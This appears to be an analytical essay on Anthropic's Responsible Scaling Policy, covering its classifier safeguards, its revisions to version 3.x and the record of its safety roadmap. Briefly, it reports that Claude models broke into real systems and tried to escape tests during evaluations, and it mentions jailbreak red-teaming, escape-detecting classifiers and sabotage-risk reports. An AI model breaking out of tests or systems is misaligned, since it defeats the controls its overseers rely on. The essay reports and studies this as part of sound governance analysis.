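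xAI, which makes the Grok models, is the most useful case because its early commitment was so loose. Its *Risk Management Framework* (2025), a draft from February, listed input and output filters among the safeguards the company "may potentially utilize" and left the choice of tests and thresholds to a later version. xAI still deployed filters before the end of the year, and its *Grok 4.1 Model Card* (2025), published in November, describes "a new and more robust input filter model". A developer can therefore build a basic filter without having firmly committed to one.

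But a filter can be much weaker than what Anthropic built. According to xAI's *Grok 4.20 Model Card* (2026), the company's input filter refuses almost all direct requests for restricted chemical and biological knowledge, but an attacker with a jailbreak does not ask directly. xAI also reports that the model gave improper answers only 1 or 2 per cent of the time when users tried jailbreaks. However, a low rate on a prepared set of attacks is much easier to achieve than resistance to experts who can adapt for months. The company said it wanted to make the model and the filter more robust.

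Anthropic would probably have put some filter on its models by the end of 2025 even without the RSP. It would have been less likely to pay hundreds of people to attack the filter, set up a process for vetting exempt users and publish a long account of what might go wrong. The RSP's written criteria included most of these measures, and xAI's draft did not. On this view, the requirement mainly affected how strong the safeguard was and how thoroughly Anthropic tested it.

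The comparison has limits. Google DeepMind had adopted a framework broadly similar to Anthropic's, yet it published almost nothing about its safeguards. Its filters may be excellent, but a framework does not reliably lead a developer to publish evidence about them. Developers' attitudes also differ. SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) wrote in 2026 that it considers refusing routine biological work as serious a risk as aiding malicious use. A company with that attitude has less reason both to adopt a strict requirement and to build a strict filter.

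Imitation makes the differences between companies harder to interpret. Anthropic claims that its RSP encouraged OpenAI and Google DeepMind to adopt frameworks, and notes that some companies later introduced similar classifiers. If rivals copied the classifiers, comparing Anthropic with them understates the RSP's effect, because the RSP influenced them too. But OpenAI launched its own biological safeguards only two months after Anthropic, so both companies may have been reacting to their models reaching a similar level of ability.

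Developers that release their model weights, as Meta has done with Llama, are a poor comparison. Anyone who downloads the weights can run the model without the developer's filter, so these developers may lack a filter because of how they release their models rather than because they had no requirement to build one.

### Law, liability and customers

The laws that now require developers to publish safety frameworks came too late to have directly caused the classifiers. The EU published its code of practice for general-purpose AI in July 2025, and California's law, SB 53, took effect at the start of 2026. Anthropic may have expected some regulation, since California's legislature passed a stricter bill in 2024, which the governor vetoed. But expecting to have to publish a framework is a weak reason to spend two years working to prevent jailbreaks.

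The law has a more visible effect on the documents. xAI (2025) states that its framework complies with California's SB 53, and the company updated that framework at the end of December, just before the act took effect. Anthropic wrote a compliance framework for the act, separate from its RSP. The blogger thezvi, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, takes this to mean that a company may write one document for the law and another "for real". If Anthropic needed a less ambitious document to satisfy the law, the law alone would probably not have led to everything the company did under the RSP. From 2026 onwards, though, legal duties may help explain why companies keep safeguards they first built voluntarily.

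Liability was already a possible cause in 2025, because a company that negligently helped someone make a weapon could face lawsuits. In a November 2026 essay, Amodei argued that AI companies should pay for harms they cause by failing to take reasonable care. But developers that did less faced the same risk of lawsuits. Liability is also a weak deterrent for the worst cases, since an attack that killed thousands of people could cost more than the company responsible could pay.

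Public criticism may explain part of what xAI did. In July, Fortune (2025) covered the missing safety report for Grok 4 and cited a Future of Life Institute assessment, which found that no major AI company was adequately addressing the risks of advanced models. xAI was publishing model cards by November. Such criticism can make a company publish something, but it puts less pressure on the company to make a filter work well when outsiders can't easily test it.

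Many businesses want a supplier with good security and may demand audits or certificates before they buy. That demand could have led to a good part of Anthropic's security work without the RSP. But customers mostly notice a misuse classifier when it blocks a legitimate request, so commercial pressure gave Anthropic reasons to weaken its classifiers. Karnofsky's causal claim is therefore more credible for the classifiers than for ordinary security controls.

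Amodei says job candidates also spread good practices. When a recruit joins Anthropic because of a responsible practice, Amodei asks them to tell the companies they turned down, and he says those companies usually take more interest in the practice afterward. thezvi suspects that some recruits may exaggerate how much the practice mattered to them to fit in. Still, Anthropic recruits many people who care about safety, so competition for staff could have given it a reason to build strong safeguards even without the RSP.

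### Work that no threshold required

On 31 August 2026, Anthropic disclosed that it had moved about 150 product engineers to work on security, reliability and privacy. The effort began in early April, and most teams had met its goals by early summer. It was therefore not a reaction to the incidents, also covered in the announcement, in which Claude models broke into real systems during tests, because Anthropic didn't find those until July.

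The company gave other reasons for the work. It thought its Mythos model was capable enough to attract well-resourced attackers, its own use of AI agents had outgrown its old controls, and it was adding infrastructure quickly. It also moved some researchers from training models to safeguards and security, and its product teams paused most new features. Each team had to meet strict criteria before returning to its earlier work.

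Anthropic does not say that any capability threshold required this. The security goals it published in February may have had some influence, but they were no longer conditions for launching a model. The episode shows that the company will spend heavily on safeguards when its leaders believe the danger is growing, which makes it more plausible that Anthropic would have done much of its ASL-3 work without a requirement.

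The July incidents did lead to other work. Anthropic paused outside tests of its unreleased models' hacking ability, and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks. It built a classifier that stops a model that tries to escape from a test, and moved high-risk tests to better-isolated systems. It asked outside testers to check their environments before each test and to monitor the models in real time. Anthropic admitted that the spring effort had overlooked evaluations, especially those run by other companies, and that it had relied largely on a single layer of defence there.

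In November 2026, Anthropic postponed the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks, until January. Amodei said that no incident prompted the decision and that the company wanted to hold itself to a higher standard, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. Mathur adds in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that the company was moving more than 100 additional employees to safety projects and had fixed over 18,000 security issues in its own systems. Amodei called the delay a significant concession, since leading American developers are rarely more than a few months apart.

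Anthropic made this decision after it had dropped its general commitment to delay models until their safeguards were ready, so a company can evidently slow down without such a rule. But by then AI agents had attacked real companies, and Amodei was publicly asking the whole industry to slow down. In May 2025, by contrast, the danger from Opus 4 was still uncertain. Without the RSP's rule for such cases, Anthropic could more easily have released the model first and waited for clearer evidence.

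## The higher levels, replaced before they applied

Anthropic's policy also called for protections stronger than ASL-3. The company withdrew those requirements when it published version 3.0 of the policy on 24 February 2026, before it had determined that any model needed them. They were harder to meet than ASL-3, and their withdrawal shows how the company treated requirements it did not expect to satisfy.

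### What ASL-4 and ASL-5 implied

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) opens with a public commitment "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without safeguards that keep the risk acceptable. Anthropic specified those safeguards in detail only up to ASL-3. For higher levels, it mainly named the capabilities that would require further safeguards. These included the ability to substantially help a moderately resourced state weapons programme (CBRN-4) and the ability to dramatically speed up AI progress (AI R&D-5).

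Karnofsky writes in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that people generally took this to mean protecting the model weights from state-backed attackers, and perhaps also resisting their jailbreaks. In *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, Williams and Freund match ASL-4 security to Security Level 4 (SL4) on a scale devised by RAND, an American research organization. The scale's top level, SL5, is meant to stop the highest-priority operations of the world's most capable hacking institutions.

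In February 2026, Anthropic's leaders saw a reasonable chance that their models would cross the two thresholds within two years, which would have triggered these requirements. Karnofsky saw no plausible way to build such strong protections in that time unless the company paused development, possibly for years, or restricted its models so heavily that the effect was similar.

### What version 3.0 changed and kept

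In version 3.0, Anthropic separated the steps it plans to take regardless of what competitors do from its recommendations for the whole industry. It moved protection against state-backed thieves into the recommendations. It also dropped the general commitment to hold back models until their safeguards were adequate.

| Subject | Version 2.2 | Version 3.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Models without adequate safeguards | Anthropic will not train or deploy them | Anthropic explains in a Risk Report why it is going ahead |
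| Known chemical and biological weapons | ASL-3 protections | ASL-3 protections as a minimum |
| Novel chemical and biological weapons | No separate category | At least ASL-3 protections, for more kinds of use |
| Theft of weights by states | Protection implied at ASL-4 | Recommendation to the industry, roughly SL4 |
| Radiological and nuclear weapons | Part of the CBRN thresholds | Removed |

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) sets a fairly specific ASL-3 minimum for misuse. The classifier guards must be at least as robust as the first Constitutional Classifiers, and the company must keep its access controls, red-teaming, bug bounties and threat intelligence. On security, Anthropic promises only "a number of noteworthy security controls". Because it makes no guarantee against attackers who adapt, it has committed only to keeping up its effort, whereas the old standard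 also specified what the effort had to achieve.

Anthropic still promises to delay models in two situations, both involving what it calls a "highly capable" model. If it has such a model and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it will wait until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it loses its lead. If every competitor with such a model can already make that argument, Anthropic will wait until its own protections are at least as good. A model counts as highly capable only if it can automate or greatly accelerate AI research, so skill with weapons, however dangerous, would not trigger either promise.

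Williams and Freund of the Centre for the Governance of AI conclude that Anthropic did not lower its existing protections and weakened only its commitment to future ones. They add that it is unclear whether the company would pause if it could not maintain even the ASL-3 minimum.

One of the requirements that Anthropic removed was close to applying. Version 2.2 required the company to make an "affirmative case" that it had dealt with the risk of a model pursuing harmful goals of its own if the model reached AI R&D-4, meaning it could do all the work of an entry-level researcher at Anthropic. On 10 February, Anthropic determined that Claude Opus 4.6 was below this threshold, but said that confidently ruling it out was getting harder and took more subjective judgment than it wanted. Two weeks later, version 3.0 dropped the threshold, so Anthropic no longer has to make the affirmative case when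 a model reaches that level. It did much of the work for Opus 4.6 anyway, because it had already chosen to publish a report on the risk of sabotage by the model.

### Three reasons for the change

Anthropic gives three main reasons for the rewrite. The first is that capability thresholds turned out to be much more ambiguous than it had expected. Its models pass most of the biology tests it can run quickly, so it can no longer argue convincingly that the risk is low. But passing them doesn't show that the risk is high either, because someone who gets good answers from a model may still fail in the laboratory.

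A laboratory trial that Anthropic supported shows how hard this is to settle. The researchers gave some of 153 novices access to AI models and the rest only the internet. In the group with AI, 5.2 per cent completed the core task, compared with 6.6 per cent of the others. If the groups were about equal in size, four people succeeded with AI and five without it. With so few successes, a rough calculation suggests that the models could have cut the success rate by three-quarters or more than doubled it. Anthropic adds that such studies take so long that more powerful models are available by the time they finish.

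This ambiguity is a good reason to distrust precise thresholds, but it does not by itself justify weaker safeguards. The old rules called for stronger protections in cases of doubt, and Anthropic could apply them at ASL-3 with what it considers reasonable effort. The ambiguity mattered at ASL-4 because the requirement was so demanding that the same caution could have stopped development for years, on evidence that would persuade few people outside the company.

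The second reason is political. Anthropic had hoped that governments would see the danger as models approached the higher thresholds and would help with safeguards that no company could manage alone. It says governments instead moved slowly and prioritized competitiveness and growth. Karnofsky gives this reason less weight. He says the poor prospects for regulation were already well known by February 2026, and that the revision was mainly about correcting design flaws.

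The third reason is that one company might be unable to build the safeguards at all. Anthropic cites RAND's judgement that SL5 is "currently not possible" and would probably need help from the national security community. That is strong evidence against promising SL5. However, for its most dangerous thresholds, Anthropic now recommends that the industry adopt security roughly in line with SL4, one level lower. RAND's statement does not show that SL4 is impossible. The main public evidence for that is Karnofsky's view that SL4 was out of reach in the time available, which depends partly on how much delay the company would accept.

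Anthropic says it could have defined ASL-4 and ASL-5 to be easy to meet, but that this would have gone against the purpose of the policy. It deserves some credit for not doing so, since outsiders would have found a quiet redefinition harder to criticize than backing away openly.

### Ambitious but achievable

Karnofsky concludes from the company's experience that a requirement works best as a forcing function when it is "ambitious but achievable". He says protecting models against jailbreaks was both, or at least turned out to be. ASL-3 security was either too easy or unrealistic, depending on how staff interpreted the requirement. The requirements for CBRN-4 and AI R&D-5 were not close to achievable. He compares this to running a race, where aiming for a personal record makes him faster than aiming for a world record would.

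In his view, Anthropic was wrong to set the old policy's targets by asking which safeguards would make the risk low without also asking whether it could build them. For version 3.0, it asked the people who would do the work whether they thought each goal was feasible.

The rule makes sense as management advice, but it limits what anyone can conclude from ASL-3. Suppose a company sets ten requirements, finds that it can meet seven, and withdraws the other three before they apply. It can then truthfully say that it met every requirement that came into force. Someone estimating the chance that the company will meet the next difficult requirement should start from seven in ten, or lower if that requirement is harder than most. On this view, the success of ASL-3 shows that a requirement can push a company to do something difficult that it is able to do, but it is little evidence of what would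 happen with dangers that call for more than the company can do.

It is also hard to know in advance what is achievable. When Anthropic wrote its first policy in 2023, almost anyone could jailbreak a model, and a cautious manager might well have judged strong protection unrealistic. By October 2026, the company had prototypes of isolated environments, five months after doubting that isolated networks would be feasible soon. The prototypes are far from enough to stop an attack by a state, but they suggest that some goals only start to look achievable once people work on them. A company that rules out doubtful goals at the start may never do that work.

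### The case against unreachable targets

Karnofsky replies that impossible requirements do harm of their own. While Anthropic was working towards ASL-3, its staff had a clear and urgent goal. With ASL-4, they seemed to have only two choices. They could gamble on projects that might produce extremely strong protection but would probably waste a lot of effort, or improve security gradually and hope that the requirement would not apply soon.

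He also thinks these requirements distorted the company's judgement of its own models. Everyone knew that declaring a model past CBRN-4 or AI R&D-5 could badly damage the company and, he believes, would do the public little good. He reports "an enormous amount of pressure" to find that the models lacked the relevant abilities, or that the safeguards were on track. He defends the company's decisions, but assessors under such pressure may not notice its effect on them. His testimony confirms, from inside the company, one of the critics' main suspicions.

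This argument is serious because a safety framework depends on honest assessment, and a company has a reason not to look for danger if finding it triggers a burdensome requirement. But ASL-3 was burdensome too, so the same logic would have justified dropping it in 2024 to help Anthropic's staff assess Claude more honestly. The argument therefore works only if the burden of ASL-4 would have far outweighed its benefits. Karnofsky believes it would have, because he expects that rivals would treat a pause by Anthropic as an opportunity and that governments would dismiss it as a false alarm.

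Karnofsky considered two ways of keeping the old requirements for longer. Anthropic could have waited and used the exception in its policy for cases where a competitor goes ahead without equivalent safeguards. He feared that this would teach other developers that they can drop a commitment once it becomes inconvenient. The company could also have published feasible goals alongside the old requirements, but he thought that two conflicting plans would confuse the staff. The new policy weakens this second objection, because it also contains both feasible goals and a more ambitious set of industry recommendations, which Anthropic calls the "north star" for planning its own safeguards. But it removed the penalty for falling short of the more ambitious set.

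### Critics and analysts

In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026), Zvi Mowshowitz argues that Anthropic broke promises people had relied on. He accepts that announcing the change early was better than silently breaking the promises later. But he points out that the old exception applied only if a competitor had reached a threshold or was about to, whereas Anthropic is now willing to reach it first. In a second post, Mowshowitz concludes that the company has "almost no meaningful commitments" left about which models it releases.

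That overlooks the two promises to delay, although they cover so few cases that he is nearly right. He also wrote that he would publicly admit his mistake if Anthropic ever paused for an extended period at real cost to itself. In November 2026, Anthropic announced a training delay of at least six weeks. Whether that counts as extended is debatable, but it is at least evidence against the view that Anthropic will always press ahead.

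Anthropic's employees had encouraged people to see the policy as binding. Oliver Habryka reports that some told him the company was aiming to withstand state-backed hackers and was ready to pause if it could not. He replied at the time that the company could not achieve this and would change the requirement before it had to meet it. He was right, and he takes this as evidence against the company's ability to judge which safety problems it can solve. Habryka thinks the old policy was unworkable and that Anthropic was right to abandon it, but he objects to the company having made the promise at all.

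The dates support part of this complaint. Karnofsky says he began pushing for the change in February 2025. Drake Thomas, an Anthropic employee quoted by thezvi, says many staff could see early discussion of something similar that January. The version of the policy that took effect in May 2025 still opened with the commitment not to train or deploy dangerous models without adequate safeguards. A company may debate its policy for a year before changing it, but outsiders who relied on the commitment during that year did not know that the person leading work on the policy wanted to remove it.

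Chris Painter of METR told *Time* that Anthropic had moved into "triage mode" because methods for assessing and reducing risk were not keeping up with the models' abilities. He liked the emphasis on public risk reports and checkable plans, but he worried about a "frog-boiling" effect, in which danger grows gradually and no single moment sets off an alarm. Ambiguous thresholds had already made warnings less clear, but the old rules at least required the company to act when a result was ambiguous.

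Williams and Freund disliked the rewrite at first but later saw it more favourably. They had never thought Anthropic was likely to pause, and they prefer a company to be honest about its limits than to make a commitment it would not keep. They value the Risk Reports because they cover models used only inside the company and explain its decisions to proceed. However, they note that Anthropic sets its own goals, judges its own progress and decides what to redact. They suggest it could have made further commitments without giving up much, such as minimum staffing for its safety goals. They also worry that other developers will copy the weaker commitments without the new reports.

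### The roadmap's record

The main replacement for the old requirements is the Frontier Safety Roadmap, a public list of dated goals that Anthropic calls ambitious but achievable. The roadmap includes no promise to delay any model if Anthropic misses a goal. Karnofsky expects embarrassment, annoyed leaders and poor performance reviews to provide enough motivation. Anthropic keeps an archive of the original wording, so readers can compare each goal with the result.

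| Goal | Original deadline | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Start one to three experimental security projects | 1 April 2026 | Two under way by 2 April |
| Report internally on how long to keep customers' data | 1 April 2026 | Completed on 29 March |
| Plan a research environment with extreme security | 15 May 2026 | Moved to 30 September, then "broadly achieved" |
| Publish policy proposals for governments | 1 July 2026 | Recorded as complete on 8 July |
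| Build a prototype that verifies which weights produced an output | 30 September 2026 | Completed |
| Check Claude's training and behaviour against its public constitution | 1 October 2026 | Retired on 19 October, partly unmet |
| Find jailbreaks better than the bug bounty does | 1 January 2027 | Completed on 6 October 2026 |

This is a decent record, but some of the goals were easy. The first only required Anthropic to choose some projects and start them, and it had said it was highly confident it would. It was only moderately confident about the red-teaming goal, which it met almost three months early. But that goal originally covered classifiers for both chemical and biological weapons, and Anthropic's reported comparison covered only the biological ones.

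The constitution in the table is a public description of the values and behaviour that Anthropic wants Claude to have. It is separate from the lists used to train the classifiers. Anthropic kept the document up to date and tested models against it. It had also promised to test its arguments about Claude's alignment thoroughly, partly by building deliberately misaligned models. It admits that it did less of this than it had intended, but doesn't explain why. It also stopped routinely checking samples of training data, for the fair reason that the checks found nothing its existing reviews had missed.

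Anthropic says it will try not to make a goal less ambitious just because it can't carry it out. When it postponed the extreme-security plan, it said it was moving people to more urgent security work. This may have been a better use of their time, but a company that had fallen behind could give the same explanation, and outsiders would struggle to tell the difference. Anthropic also decided not to set a new goal on data retention after its internal report, because it thought other internal processes would move the work forward well enough. If so, some major safety projects can progress without being on the public list.

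Several of the larger goals are still open. By January 2027, Anthropic aims to have a system that investigates coordinated misuse of its models, such as their use for espionage, with little or no human involvement. By the same date, it aims to keep central records of all its critical AI development. Its broad list of security improvements is due by July 2027. None of these goals includes a date for protecting model weights against states.

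### Thresholds that moved again

Anthropic revised the policy four more times by July 2026. Version 3.1, in April, clarified that the company remained free to pause whenever it saw fit. Version 3.2, later that month, let the Long-Term Benefit Trust request external reviews and approve the reviewers. Version 3.4, in July, requires Anthropic to disclose each redaction in its public Risk Reports, but Anthropic must now show the full text to at least 200 employees rather than to all staff with regular clearance.

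Two of the revisions made thresholds harder to reach. According to the changelog in Anthropic's policy, version 3.3 introduced the new definition for novel weapons on 26 May 2026, replacing "significantly help" with the stricter "functionally substitute". The new wording was therefore already in force in June, when Anthropic found Mythos 5 below the threshold. Anthropic says the new definition describes the threat better, and it may, since many tools help experts without making a new weapon feasible. But the change also meant that the company did not yet have to extend its protections to more kinds of use.

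The other change concerns the threshold for automated AI research. A model crosses this threshold if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI tools have plausibly helped to double the pace of AI progress. Doubling means achieving two years' progress in one. If computing power and better methods would normally make training nine times as effective in a year, a doubled pace would make it 81 times as effective (nine times nine).

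In version 3.4, Anthropic specified that the second test measures the actual pace of progress. If AI tools doubled the speed of research while a shortage of chips halved it, progress would continue at its old rate, and the model would not cross the threshold by this test. Anthropic chose this measure because it wants to detect the start of runaway acceleration, which would not be happening in that case. Yet the model would be just as capable as if chips were plentiful. The same threshold determines when a model is "highly capable", and so when Anthropic's remaining promises to delay can apply.
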